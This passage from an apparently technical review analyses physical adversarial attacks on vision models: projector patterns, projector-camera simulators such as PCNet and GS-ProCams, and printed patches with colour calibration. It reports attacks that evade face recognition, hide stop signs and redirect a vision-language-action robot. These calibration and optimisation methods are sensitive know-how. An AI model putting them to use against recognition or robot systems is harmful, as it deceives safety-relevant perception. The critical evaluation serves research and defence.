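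| | Man and colleagues | Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Lovisotto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 100 random colours | 6 patterns | 27 uniform colours and one image without projection |
| Other data needed | Measurements of illuminance and exposure | Alignment of projector and camera pixels | None for fitting |
| What they fit | 9 numbers for the ghost | 12 numbers per pixel and 3 response curves | One small network for the whole object |
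| Main assumption | Colours add after a brightness correction | Colours add, and all projector pixels share the same response | Pixels with the same surface colour react alike |
| Likely failure | Faint colours, different exposure | Dark surfaces, extreme inputs, movement | Uneven light, gloss, colours between the three levels |

### When the projector is too poor to calibrate

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, tried OPAD's procedure on a portable projector and a phone camera. The readings for different input levels overlapped so much that they could obtain only a rough response curve. They blame low-quality optics and moiré, the stripes that appear when the pixel grids or the timing of the projector and the camera do not match. Their method therefore uses the rough curve and some knowledge of the devices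 to restrict the pattern to features that should survive projection and capture, rather than trying to predict each perceived pixel.

| Device effect | Adjustment during optimisation |
|---|---|
| The projector has a lower resolution than its input signal | A penalty on differences between pixels within blocks of 8 by 8 |
| The response curve is uncertain | Input values stay in a roughly linear range, whose limits shift randomly by up to 5 levels |
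| Moiré adds stripes | Random artificial stripes overlay the pattern |
| Projector and camera distort colours | The pattern is grey |

The attack also optimises one pattern for five photographs of the attacker's face from slightly different viewpoints, which makes exact alignment between the projector and the face less important. Random changes in brightness simulate variation in the room lighting.

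The method attacks a face recognition system, which turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues tested parts of the method on a white plastic head with one target person. The figures below are averages over three recognition models.

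| Version | Digital similarity | Physical similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| With the resolution adjustment | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| With the colour adjustments | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

All three versions used grey patterns, so the colour adjustments in the last row are presumably the simulated moiré and the restricted range. The experiment does not separate the two, and Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the last version also includes the resolution adjustment. The resolution adjustment raised the physical score slightly but hardly reduced the drop. Each physical score is the best of three photographs of a single head, so a difference of 0.03 could easily come from the choice of photograph.

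In a wider test on five real people, grey patterns had an average physical similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for coloured ones. On five masks and head moulds, the averages were 0.58 for grey and 0.57 for colour. Removing colour therefore didn't reduce similarity here and may have increased it, probably because a grey pattern has no hue for the devices to distort. This may not hold for traffic signs, whose meaning depends more on colour.

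Jiang and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 14% from digital to physical across their experiments. The colour adjustments account for only a small part of why the drop was so low. On the plastic head, scores fell by about 18% without the adjustments and 12% with them. All the physical scores in this comparison, including the baseline's, were well above the thresholds, so the adjustments widened the attack's margin but would not have changed its success rate.

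### Testing the fitted model

A fitted model can reproduce its calibration images and still predict new ones badly. The standard precaution is to hold some colours out of the fit and measure the error on them. Lovisotto and colleagues report the error on the colours they fitted, which was always below 0.03 for the three channels together, or 1% per channel (about 2.5 levels out of 255). A stricter test would be to project colours halfway between the three calibration levels, where the network has to interpolate.

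Testing the matrix of Man and colleagues on randomly held-out colours would reveal little. With 100 readings and three unknowns per camera channel, the error on new colours should be only about 3% larger than on the fitted ones if the model is right. Serious errors are more likely under conditions missing from the calibration, so it would be more informative to hold out an entire lamp power, distance or object colour.

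A small error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In bright sunlight, where a projector barely changes the surface, a model that ignores the projector would predict the pixels quite accurately. Dividing the model's error by the error of this "no change" prediction shows how much of the projector's effect the model captures. It would also make the prediction errors from Lovisotto and colleagues comparable between light levels.

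Calibration colours usually fill the whole picture, but attack patterns have edges. Blur and misalignment can shift or soften every boundary in a pattern while barely affecting a uniform colour, so the test images should contain detail as fine as the attack's. The results should include a map of errors as well as an average, because if 1% of the pixels are wrong by 30 levels and the rest are perfect, the root-mean-square error is only 3 levels. Nayar and colleagues' compensated images had errors below 3 levels, yet faint squares remained visible because people notice sharp edges. They could not correct these edges because their camera had a lower resolution than the projector.

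Repeated captures of the same pattern show how much of the prediction error no model could remove. Suppose the prediction error is 5 levels and repeated captures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3. Squared errors add, so the systematic error is √(25 − 9), or 4 levels. A better model could reduce the systematic error, but only averaging several frames would reduce the variation between captures. Repeating the captures on another day, after setting up the devices again, would include errors that a quick series misses.

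Some attacks have still worked after changes of this kind. Lovisotto and colleagues calibrated with a webcam and filmed with a phone. They also used patterns from the laboratory on a road with a similar light level, about 120 lux, without refitting the model. Both sign classifiers missed the stop sign throughout the approach, and two object detectors missed it more than 77% of the time. The optimisation had allowed for random brightness changes of up to 13 levels, several times the calibration error, so the result is stronger evidence of the pattern's tolerance than of the model's accuracy. Man and colleagues also reused their laboratory model outdoors, but their success rates there were about 30% lower than in the laboratory at the same distance. They attribute the drop partly to reusing the model.

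A classifier can respond differently to the predicted and actual pixels even when the prediction is accurate, because the effect of an error depends on its direction. The sign classifiers of Lovisotto and colleagues take images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Suppose a simplified classifier gives these values weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, and every value is wrong by one level. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 55 times the effect of a single error. If every error has the sign that raises the score, the average pixel error is the same, but the score changes by 3,072 times the effect of a single error.

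Optimisation makes the harmful case more likely, because it can exploit errors in the channel model. The ISP proxy of Phan and colleagues had a related weakness in that it predicted images well but gave poor gradients. Validation should therefore include optimised patterns as well as random colours, and for each optimised pattern it should compare the classifier's scores on the predicted image and on several photographs. If the scores are consistently higher on the predicted images, the attack is exploiting errors in the channel model, even if the pixel errors look small.

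## Learned simulators of projector, scene and camera

The models in the previous section predict a camera pixel from the projector light that falls directly on the surface shown at that pixel. In real scenes, light also bounces between surfaces, the projector blurs its picture, and some areas lie in shadow. A project-and-capture simulator is designed to render the whole photograph, including these effects, for any projected pattern. Researchers developed such simulators for projection mapping, which uses light to change how objects look, and have since used them to compute attacks.

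### The light transport matrix

Light adds, so a large table of weights can describe everything that happens between a projector and a camera as long as nothing moves. If projector pixel j emits the light e_j, camera pixel i receives

y_i = Σ_j A_ij e_j + b_i.

The weight A_ij is the fraction of the light from projector pixel j that reaches camera pixel i by any route, and b_i is the background light. These weights form the light transport matrix A. The equation describes light rather than pixel values, so the projector response is applied before it and the camera's tone curve after it.

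Suppose one projector pixel lights a wall and another lights the floor next to it. Their respective weights are 0.60 and 0.10 for the camera pixel that shows the wall, and 0.05 and 0.50 for the one that shows the floor. The 0.10 weight comes from light that reflects off the floor onto the wall. OPAD's equation leaves out this indirect light. For each camera pixel, it keeps only the weight of the projector pixel that directly lights the surface shown, and sets the others to zero.

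Measuring the full matrix takes a lot of time and storage. Huang and Ling used a projector image of 256 by 256 pixels and a camera image of 320 by 240, which makes about 5 billion pairs of pixels. With nine colour weights per pair, the matrix has 45 billion weights and takes up about 180 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The direct way to measure the weights is to switch on one colour of one projector pixel at a time, which takes 196,608 photographs. Huang and Ling captured 500 training images in three minutes, and at that speed the measurement would take 20 hours. If both images had 800 by 800 pixels, it would take eight days, and the matrix would fill about 15 terabytes.

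A single projector pixel is also so dim that many of its weights would disappear in the sensor noise. Lighting many pixels at once helps, and most weights are close to zero. However, *GS-ProCams* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the quality of the result still generally depends on dense sampling and special methods for large matrices. If the camera moves, the measurement has to start again.

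### PCNet, a neural network for one viewpoint

Huang and Ling's projector attack, SPAA, replaces the matrix with a neural network called PCNet, which predicts the photograph y that the camera would take of the scene under a projected pattern. Its inputs are the digital pattern p, a photograph x of the scene under plain grey projector light, and a mask m of the areas that the projector lights directly.

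One part of the network, WarpingNet, works out which point of the pattern lands on each camera pixel. It first shifts, rotates, stretches and slants the whole pattern, then bends it smoothly, and finally adjusts individual positions with a small network. If W(p) is the aligned pattern, multiplying three images pixel by pixel gives a rough estimate of the reflected light:

s = W(p) × m × x.

The mask removes the pattern from shadows, and the photograph x keeps dark surfaces dark. A second part, ShadingNet, predicts the final image from s, x and the masked pattern W(p) × m. It has to learn the effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as colour mixing, blur, indirect light and the camera's tone curve.

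Huang and Ling train a separate PCNet for each scene on 500 projected images paired with their photographs. The training loss combines the absolute difference between predicted and real pixels with a term based on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. Training takes about six and a half minutes on three graphics cards. Removing the mask and the rough estimate s raised the prediction error (L2 distance) on colourful test images from 10.5 to 12.0, so telling the network where light can fall evidently helps, even with 500 training examples.

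To compute a targeted attack, SPAA looks for a pattern that makes

−f_t(y) + ‖y − x‖₂

small, where f_t is the classifier's probability for the chosen class and the second term measures the visible change. (For untargeted attacks, the first term becomes the probability of the correct class, with a plus sign.) SPAA works on one term at a time. If the predicted probability is below 0.9 or the change is below a chosen threshold, it strengthens the attack, and otherwise it makes the pattern less visible.

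Huang and Ling projected the results onto 13 real scenes, with ten target classes per scene. The table gives the physical success rates of these targeted attacks. ΔE measures how different two colours look, and a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable.

| Threshold for visible change | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 2.6–2.8 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 3.1–3.3 (VGG-16: 3.4) |
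| 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 3.8–4.2 |
| 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 4.4–4.8 |

Untargeted attacks succeeded in every scene except for two failures on Inception v3 at the lowest threshold. With only 13 scenes, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 75%.

Huang and Ling compared SPAA with a shortcut that attacks a photograph digitally and then uses a second network to invert the projector. At about the same visibility as SPAA with a threshold of 5, the shortcut had success rates of 20.0%, 40.8% and 33.9% on the three classifiers. SPAA roughly doubled these rates by including the projector's limits in the optimisation, though part of the difference may come from the second network, which had no mask and handled shadows badly.

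PCNet's average error on the test images, 10.5, is larger than the change that the weakest attack patterns made to the photograph, about 6.4 on the same measure. An attack can still succeed with this model. The error is probably smaller for the attack patterns, which were much less colourful than the test images. An attack also depends mainly on the difference between the photographs with and without the pattern, so an error that affects both equally has little effect on it. Aiming for a probability of 0.9 leaves a further margin for error.

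### CAPAA: several classifiers, still one viewpoint

SPAA makes each pattern for one classifier and one camera position. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept PCNet and changed the attack. They summed the losses of three classifiers, so a single pattern has to fool all of them. They also weighted each update with an attention map, which marks the regions that contribute most to the classifiers' decisions. This concentrates the pattern on the object. When the camera moves, a pattern on the background can end up outside the picture or behind the object.

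For targeted attacks, an adjusted loss requires the chosen class to score clearly higher than similar classes. Without this, a teddy bear meant to be classified as a rooster might be classified as a hen.

Li and colleagues tested ten objects with seven camera settings: the original position, four angles up to 30 degrees away, and two other focal lengths. The average untargeted success rate was 82.0% for CAPAA and 64.7% for SPAA. Removing CAPAA's attention map left its average success rate at 82.0% but made the patterns more visible, raising ΔE from 3.8 to 4.7 at the loosest threshold.

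CAPAA's lead over SPAA may have little to do with camera movement. Li and colleagues write that SPAA attacked each classifier individually, which should favour SPAA. But ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers give 210 trials, and one of SPAA's reported rates, 68.73%, does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 210. It matches 433 out of 630, and there would be 630 trials if each of SPAA's three patterns was tested on all three classifiers. If so, two thirds of SPAA's trials tested a pattern on a classifier it was not made for. On four other classifiers that neither attack had used, CAPAA was only 2 to 4 points ahead.

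PCNet still learns from a single camera position, so the optimisation has no information about how the pattern looks from the side. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attack depend on the camera's position.

### DeProCams, DPCS and GS-ProCams

A simulator can predict the image from a new viewpoint only if it represents the scene in three dimensions. DeProCams estimates the depth of every camera pixel and uses the geometry of the projector and camera to align the pattern, but it computes the shading with a neural network. DPCS calculates the shading physically by path tracing, which follows simulated light as it bounces between surfaces. Both recover some of the scene's geometry or material but remain limited to the viewpoint of the training photographs. GS-ProCams, by Deng and colleagues, combines photographs from many viewpoints into one model of the scene.

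| Model | What it needs or assumes | What it can predict without refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Light transport matrix | Nothing moves, and light adds | Any pattern, with indirect light, from the same viewpoint |
| PCNet | Nothing moves, and new patterns resemble the training images | New patterns from the same viewpoint |
| DeProCams | Manual calibration with a checkerboard | New patterns from the same viewpoint |
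| DPCS | Manual calibration, and a surface shape measured in advance | New patterns, with indirect light, from the same viewpoint |
| GS-ProCams | A fixed projector and surface, overlapping photographs, no glass or strong gloss | New patterns from new viewpoints |

Deng and colleagues compared the last three models on seven real scenes, using patterns that were not in the training data. They retrained DeProCams and DPCS at each of eight new viewpoints per scene, while GS-ProCams predicted those views from its existing fit. The table shows their results converted to a typical error per colour value, in levels out of 255.

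| Model | Error with 100 training patterns | Error with 25 training patterns |
|---|---|---|
| DeProCams | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| DPCS | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| GS-ProCams without projector blur | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| GS-ProCams | 12.6 | 13.2 |

GS-ProCams was about as accurate as DPCS, even without training on the new viewpoints. Its blur term, a single 5 by 5 grid of weights for the whole picture, affected accuracy more than the choice between these two models. Without the blur term, GS-ProCams was less accurate than DeProCams with 100 training patterns. Models that leave out blur, as OPAD's equation does, may therefore be much less accurate on finely detailed patterns.

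### The scene model behind VIPA

*VIPA* uses GS-ProCams to compute a single pattern that works from many directions. The simulator represents the scene as many flat, soft-edged discs, known as 2D Gaussians. Each disc has a position, orientation, size, opacity, roughness and albedo (the fraction of each colour it reflects).

To render a pixel, the simulator follows the camera's line of sight and blends the discs it meets, starting with the nearest. The weight of disc i is

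w_i = α_i × Π_(j<i) (1 − α_j),

where α is the opacity at that point and the product runs over all the discs in front. If the nearest disc has an opacity of 0.8 and the next one 0.5, their weights are 0.8 and 0.1. The simulator blends depth, albedo and roughness in this way. The depth gives a point in space, and the projector's position and lens geometry determine which projector pixel lights that point.

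Three equations then lead from the digital pattern to the perceived pixel:

L_in = κ ∗ (G p^γ_p)

L_out = f × L_in × cos θ

y = clamp((L_out + L_amb)^(1/γ_c), 0, 1).

In the equation for L_in, the exponent γ_p converts digital values into light, G is the projector's brightness, and κ is the blur that spreads each projector pixel's light over its neighbours. The asterisk denotes convolution, which applies the blur.

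L_out is the light that the surface sends to the camera. The function f describes reflection as the sum of a matte part, the albedo divided by π, and a glossy part whose highlight widens with roughness. θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface, so a surface that faces the projector receives the most light. (The VIPA paper prints the viewing direction in this term, but Deng and colleagues use the direction of the projector's light, as the physics requires.)

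L_amb is the ambient term, a colour that each disc contributes, which can vary with viewing direction. The exponent 1/γ_c models the camera's tone curve, and "clamp" limits values to the range 0 to 1.

For example, let p = 0.5, γ_p = γ_c = 2.2 and G = 3, on a matte surface with an albedo of 0.6 that the light hits at 30 degrees. Then L_in is 0.65 and L_out is 0.11. With an ambient term of 0.05, the pixel value is 0.43, or 110 out of 255. If p rises to 0.6 over a wide area, the value becomes 126. If only one projector pixel rises to 0.6 and the blur leaves 40% of its light in place, the value at that spot is only 117. An optimiser that uses the simulator can therefore account for the fact that fine detail needs a larger change in projector input for the same effect.

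The ambient term does not depend on the pattern, so the simulator cannot reproduce, for example, the red tint that a red pattern on the wall can give the floor, although the light transport matrix and DPCS can. Deng and colleagues accept this error to save computing time, and note that the ambient term and the albedo partly compensate for it during fitting.

To fit the simulator, the VIPA researchers photographed each scene from 18 viewpoints. At each viewpoint they projected five images: black, white, grey, a calibration pattern and a colour pattern that differed between viewpoints. This gave 90 photographs, and fitting took about 15 minutes. The black images help separate ambient light from projector light, and the calibration pattern lets software reconstruct the camera positions.

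The untargeted attack then lowers the average score of the correct class across all viewpoints v and classifiers k:

L_adv = (1/V) Σ_v Σ_k ω_k z_k(y_v).

V is the number of viewpoints, ω_k is the weight of a classifier, and z_k is its raw score for the correct class. As in SPAA, the optimisation alternates between strengthening the attack and reducing its visibility.

### How well VIPA works from new viewpoints

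The researchers tested each of five scenes from 20 random viewpoints not used for fitting. They ran every method against three classifiers at three visibility thresholds, for a total of 900 untargeted and 900 targeted trials per method. The brackets give the lowest and highest averages for a single scene.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% (46.7–70.0) | 7.2% (4.4–12.8) |
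| CAPAA | 56.9% (49.4–65.0) | 18.8% (5.6–36.1) |
| VIPA, separate pattern for each classifier | 67.1% (58.9–78.3) | 21.8% (11.1–50.6) |
| VIPA | 74.9% (63.3–91.1) | 32.0% (17.8–55.6) |

VIPA had the highest success rate in all five scenes, for both kinds of attack. Its patterns were about as visible as those of the other methods, with a ΔE of around 1.6. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but one can estimate them from the differences within each scene.

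| VIPA's lead | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Over SPAA, untargeted | 17 points | 13 to 20 |
| Over CAPAA, untargeted | 18 points | 2 to 34 |
| Over SPAA, targeted | 25 points | 5 to 44 |
| Over CAPAA, targeted | 13 points | 7 to 19 |

These intervals treat the five scenes as a random sample, and they are rough because there are so few scenes. VIPA is very probably better than both, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The large number of trials adds little precision because many of them share an object, as with OPAD's 64 attacks.

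This test used each SPAA pattern only against the classifier it was made for, and CAPAA's advantage over SPAA in untargeted attacks disappeared. This supports the suspicion about the earlier comparison.

The untargeted rates are probably too high for every method. The classifiers sometimes label the same clean object differently from different angles, so the researchers took the most frequent label as the correct one. A photograph that a classifier would have mislabelled without any attack therefore counts as a successful attack. The paper gives no control rate for clean photographs from the test viewpoints. This problem affects the targeted rates less.

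A further experiment on three new scenes varied the number of viewpoints in the attack loss.

| Viewpoints in the attack loss | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

With one viewpoint, VIPA did about as well as SPAA and CAPAA did in the other scenes. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from averaging over viewpoints, and the simulator matters mainly because it makes that possible. The patterns also became slightly more visible with more viewpoints (ΔE rose from about 1.4 to 1.6), which may explain a small part of the gain. Targeted success was still rising steeply at 18 viewpoints, so adding more might help.

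With the same 18 viewpoints, VIPA reached 90.9% in these three scenes and 74.9% in the original five. For targeted attacks, it reached 51.5% and 32.0%. The choice of scenes made about as much difference as the choice of method, and these percentages give little indication of how often the attack would work on an arbitrary object.

### Physical and neural models compared

Physical models need less data because they do not have to learn how light behaves. When Deng and colleagues reduced the number of training patterns from 100 to 25, the error of DeProCams, which uses neural shading, rose by almost a quarter, while that of GS-ProCams rose by about 4% and that of DPCS hardly changed. PCNet's 500 training pairs cannot be compared directly with these numbers because Huang and Ling do not report results for smaller sets.

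More viewpoints did not improve the predictions much either. With 100 patterns in total, GS-ProCams was almost as accurate with four training viewpoints as with 25, and was clearly worse only with two. An attack apparently needs more viewpoints than the simulator does, because four may be enough to learn what the scene looks like, but the optimised pattern has to work from many directions.

Physical parameters are also easier to interpret. If a prediction is too blurred or too dark, a researcher can check the fitted blur, albedo or ambient light, whereas a single weight in PCNet can't be interpreted on its own. But individual parameters can be wrong even when the prediction is good, so a fitted albedo is weak evidence of the surface's true albedo. On a matte surface, a higher albedo can offset a dimmer projector, just as V and M can offset each other in OPAD. Deng and colleagues also report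 that errors elsewhere in the model can make the geometry and materials ambiguous.

A physical model fails when the scene breaks its assumptions. GS-ProCams cannot handle glass or mirror-like surfaces, and it uses a single blur, which is wrong for deep scenes where some parts are in focus and others are not. VIPA had trouble with a dark basketball, which reflected too little light for an accurate reconstruction, and with a potted plant whose leaves hid one another. A neural network could in principle learn a mirror reflection from a fixed viewpoint, because it only has to reproduce the photographs, but nothing in that training would make the reflection move correctly when the camera moves.

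When only the camera moves, GS-ProCams does not need refitting, because one photograph of the calibration pattern is enough to find the new camera position. PCNet, DeProCams and DPCS need new training data in that case. When the object moves, VIPA's pattern no longer lines up with it, and even a slight shift often forced the researchers to restart the experiment. A large change in room lighting also invalidates the fit. *Setup-Independent Full Projector Compensation* (2026) reports that methods for correcting projected images must likewise be adapted, recalibrated or retrained after any change to the hardware.

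A network trained on many scenes can shorten the refitting. In *FF-ProCams*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a network to predict a scene model directly from eight views of an object in 0.13 seconds. The model consists of soft-edged three-dimensional blobs (3D Gaussians) with material properties, instead of the flat discs of GS-ProCams. They trained the network on computer-generated scenes that combined 105 shapes with 43 materials. On shapes outside the training set, its typical error was about 4 levels, compared with 6 for GS-ProCams fitted to 297 views. GS-ProCams's error rose to about 40 levels when it was fitted to only eight views. Deng and colleagues had found four viewpoints sufficient, but their camera stayed on one side of the scene, whereas the views in *FF-ProCams* went all the way around the object.

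These errors come from photographs of 128 by 128 pixels in which both the projector and the camera were simulated. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on 25 real objects and tested it on 15 others, where the predictions looked plausible. They give no error figures for the real objects, citing sensor noise, imperfect calibration, the projector's nonlinear response and more complex reflections. The speed applies only to the calculation. A new scene also needs at least 24 photographs, three from each of the eight views, and the object has to be turned between views.

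## Channel models for printed patterns and displays

A project-and-capture simulator assumes that the pattern arrives as light on a surface that stays visible underneath. A print replaces that surface, while a transparent display in front of the lens adds its own light to the picture. If m is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, the two models are

print: y = m C(p) + (1 − m) x

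transparent display: y = x + D(p).

C predicts the colour the camera records for each printed colour, and D predicts the light the display adds at each pixel. For the display, x is the picture taken through the device with its screen off, so x already includes any loss of light in the device.

A print can make a pixel darker than the surface it covers, which a projector cannot do. It also hides the object's own colour, so the bright red shirt that was hard for OPAD would not hinder a patch covering it. The ink and paper limit the pixel values instead. If white paper reflects 85% of the light and black ink 5%, the brightest part of a patch is 17 times as bright as the darkest, both in an office and in sunlight. A print therefore keeps its contrast in daylight, where a projection washes out, but it is not visible in the dark.

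Covering part of an object can also cause errors by itself. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared each printed adversarial decal on vehicles seen from above with an ordinary decal of the same size. For the four object detectors tested, the ordinary decal accounted for about a third to nine tenths of the attack's apparent success.

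### The non-printability score

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced the non-printability score in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), where they attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The score penalises colours that are not on a list P of printable ones:

NPS(p) = Σ_i Π_(c ∈ P) |p_i − c|.

Here p_i is the colour of pixel i, and |p_i − c| is its distance from the printable colour c. If a pixel matches any colour on the list, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. The attacker multiplies the score by a weight and adds it to the quantity that the optimisation minimises.

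The product has an awkward property. With 30 colours on the list, a pixel at a distance of 0.5 from every one of them scores 0.5³⁰, or about a billionth, although it matches none. Using only the distance to the nearest colour avoids this, but then the gradient ignores all the others. Shrestha and colleagues use a soft minimum instead:

−β log Σ_k exp(−d_k/β),

where d_k is the perceptual colour difference from ink k and β is 0.25. If the two nearest inks are at distances of 2.0 and 2.1, they contribute about 60% and 40% of the gradient. They keep the original score mainly so that readers can compare their results with earlier studies.

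The main weakness, which a better formula does not fix, is that a palette lists the permitted colours without predicting how each will look to the camera. If the list contains a dull red, (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and the optimisation chooses it, the score is zero. But the printer may lay down a darker red, which the camera records as (0.55, 0.20, 0.12), so the classifier receives a colour that the attacker never tested. According to Shrestha and colleagues, studies also typically use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer.

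A learned colour map C predicts the recorded colour, so the optimisation can compensate by sending a brighter red. An accurate map also makes the list unnecessary, because C(p) is always a colour that results from printing and photographing some digital value. These colours form the print's achievable set.

### Printing a palette and photographing it

To fit such a map, researchers print a board of known colours, photograph it where the patch will go, and average the pixels in each square. They then choose the C that minimises

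Σ_k ‖C(d_k) − q_k‖²,

where d_k is the digital colour of square k and q_k is its photographed colour. The network that Lovisotto and colleagues fitted to projected colours also needed the surface colour as an input. A print covers the surface, so three input numbers are enough.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), Zheng, Fan and colleagues called their channel model a digital-to-physical module. They took the idea from *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), an attack with printed clothing. They printed 512 colours, photographed the sheet from 50 cm and trained a small network with 100 hidden units to predict the photographed colours from the digital ones. On those 512 colours, the mean squared error was 0.0001, a typical error of about 2.5 levels out of 255.

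They also tested the map on an adversarial sticker, where the error was much larger. The map reduced the difference between the digital file and the photograph of the sticker from about 30 levels to about 20, and structural similarity rose only from 0.55 to 0.62. Blur, misalignment and noise, which the averaged palette squares do not show, probably account for much of the remaining error.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on the attack as well, using forehead stickers meant to stop a system from recognising the wearer. Without a sticker, the similarity to the wearer's reference photograph was between 0.87 and 0.95. The table shows how far each sticker lowered this similarity, and a larger drop means a stronger attack.

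| Person | Drop without the colour map | Drop with the colour map |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 02 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The map lowered similarity for all three people, but it accounts for only about 8% of the total drop. Another comparison, also with three people, suggests that variation between photographs matters at least as much. The average similarity under three light levels fell from 0.47 to 0.39 when the optimisation also included different facial expressions and random lighting changes.

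A colour map can also use neighbouring pixels. *PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch that stays in the camera's view and causes errors only when a trigger appears. Its printed board has coloured blocks and position markers that divide it into small areas. Each area gets its own geometric correction, so the model can follow a surface that is not flat. For colour, Yuan, Kong and colleagues fit a single convolutional layer that calculates each output pixel from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. This layer can represent colour mixing and slight blur, but it cannot reproduce a tone curve because it has no nonlinear step. Zheng and colleagues' network can learn a tone curve but cannot represent blur.

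### TRAP and the missing comparison

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same method against vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacked models first produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to pick up. A patch on the table changes this plan, so that a robot told to pick up a carrot reaches for a knife.

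Their colour map is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units and 387 parameters. They fitted it using a colour board and a photograph of its printed copy. At each optimisation step, they pass the patch through the colour map and then through a geometric transformation that places it on the table in the image.

Huang and colleagues state that a patch optimised without calibration loses much of its effect after printing. Their evidence is a set of images in which the calibrated prediction looks closer to the real photograph than the uncalibrated one. They report no physical success rate without calibration, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Zheng and colleagues test the attack itself, though only in a small comparison.

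With calibration, a patch lying uncovered on the table changed at least one planning step in 13 of 15 trials. The robot completed the attacker's task in 5 of the 15, which is compatible with a true rate between 12% and 62%. In a harder test, a larger patch served as a tablecloth with objects standing on it. A version optimised directly in pixels succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and a smoother, less conspicuous version in 17 of 50.

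The same robot model had an average success rate of 76% in simulation, but the simulation used other objects and layouts, so printing alone does not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute failures to large arm movements that changed the view and to cases where the model drew its box around the patch itself. A more accurate colour map would probably not have prevented most of these failures, since neither cause is a colour error.

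They also propose a defence that does not depend on the channel. A separate object detector checks whether the planned box matches the object named in the instruction. For the model in the physical trials, the check rejected 92.5% of attacks and accepted 87% of normal plans, so a robot that stopped at every rejection would interrupt about one normal plan in eight.

### How much a printer changes the colours

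Biton and colleagues, who developed PAPLA, report that 99% of pixels differ between a digital patch and its printed version. This figure, like their count for repeated photographs of a static scene, includes differences of any size, so it doesn't measure how much printing damages the pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on the printer and material they planned to use, scanned it, and corrected its geometry with four corner markers. The median difference between a requested colour and its reproduction was a ΔE of 14.4, which is easily visible. For one colour in 20, the difference exceeded 24.9. Average chroma, a measure of how far a colour is from grey, fell by 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

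The scanner uses its own even light and its own sensor, so the chart describes ink on a material rather than the pixels an airborne camera would record. To cover the rest of the channel, the optimisation randomly varies the material's reflectance, its gloss and the lighting. Reproducing a measured colour on paper also requires a reverse lookup to find the printer input that produced it, because the printer would change the measured colour again if sent it directly.

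### Nested constraints and a failed hypothesis

Shrestha and colleagues impose the printer's limits together with several others. Each level keeps all the constraints of the levels before it.

| Level | Added constraint | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Band limit | Detail too fine for the camera to resolve from the air |
| 2 | Smoothness, relaxed at the edges of a reference design | Speckle |
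| 3 | Palette | Colours outside the chosen ink set |
| 4 | Closeness to the reference design | Patterns unlike an ordinary cargo marking |

The band limit depends on

ρ = R g / s,

the number of pattern pixels that fall within one image pixel. R is the number of pattern pixels along one side of the decal, s is the length of that side, and g is the distance on the ground that one image pixel covers. With R = 256, s = 2 m and g = 5.6 cm, ρ is about 7.2. The camera therefore records the whole decal as only about 36 by 36 pixels, and the optimisation blurs the pattern accordingly. At level 4, the number of values it can adjust falls from 196,608 to 1,386.

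In simulation, a smaller decal succeeded in 4.2% of cases at level 0 and 0.1% at level 4. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the palette, because all the constraints change together. Shrestha and colleagues therefore optimised two level-4 decals with the same 17 recorded settings that differed only in their ink set, which was either a uniform RGB grid or the measured colours. They repeated each optimisation three times.

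The restriction to printable colours did not consistently weaken the attack, though one would expect it to. The decal with measured colours did better on three of six segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. It did worse on a segmentation model that takes text prompts and on two of the four detectors. The remaining differences were too small to interpret.

Shrestha and colleagues' main hypothesis was that a printer's palette helps because it is duller and contains less fine detail, so the optimisation concentrates on structures that survive imaging from the air. They tested this with 11 more decals on one segmentation model. Raising the palette's chroma to the level of the RGB grid hardly changed the success rate, and halving the chroma weakened the attack. Varying the number of inks from 3 to 32 produced no trend. These results contradict the hypothesis, which the researchers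 report as unsupported.

The particular hues can apparently matter a great deal. Three palettes with random hues, but with the same number of inks and lightness as the measured set and similar chroma, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Repeated runs with the same palette typically varied by 1.8 points. The evidence for a general hue effect rests mostly on the 3.5% result, since the other two are close enough for their difference to be chance. Three palettes with one run each are too few to establish how often hue has a large effect. Until someone explains the effect, a palette's size or dullness is a poor basis for predicting how well a printed attack will work.

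### A transparent display in front of the lens

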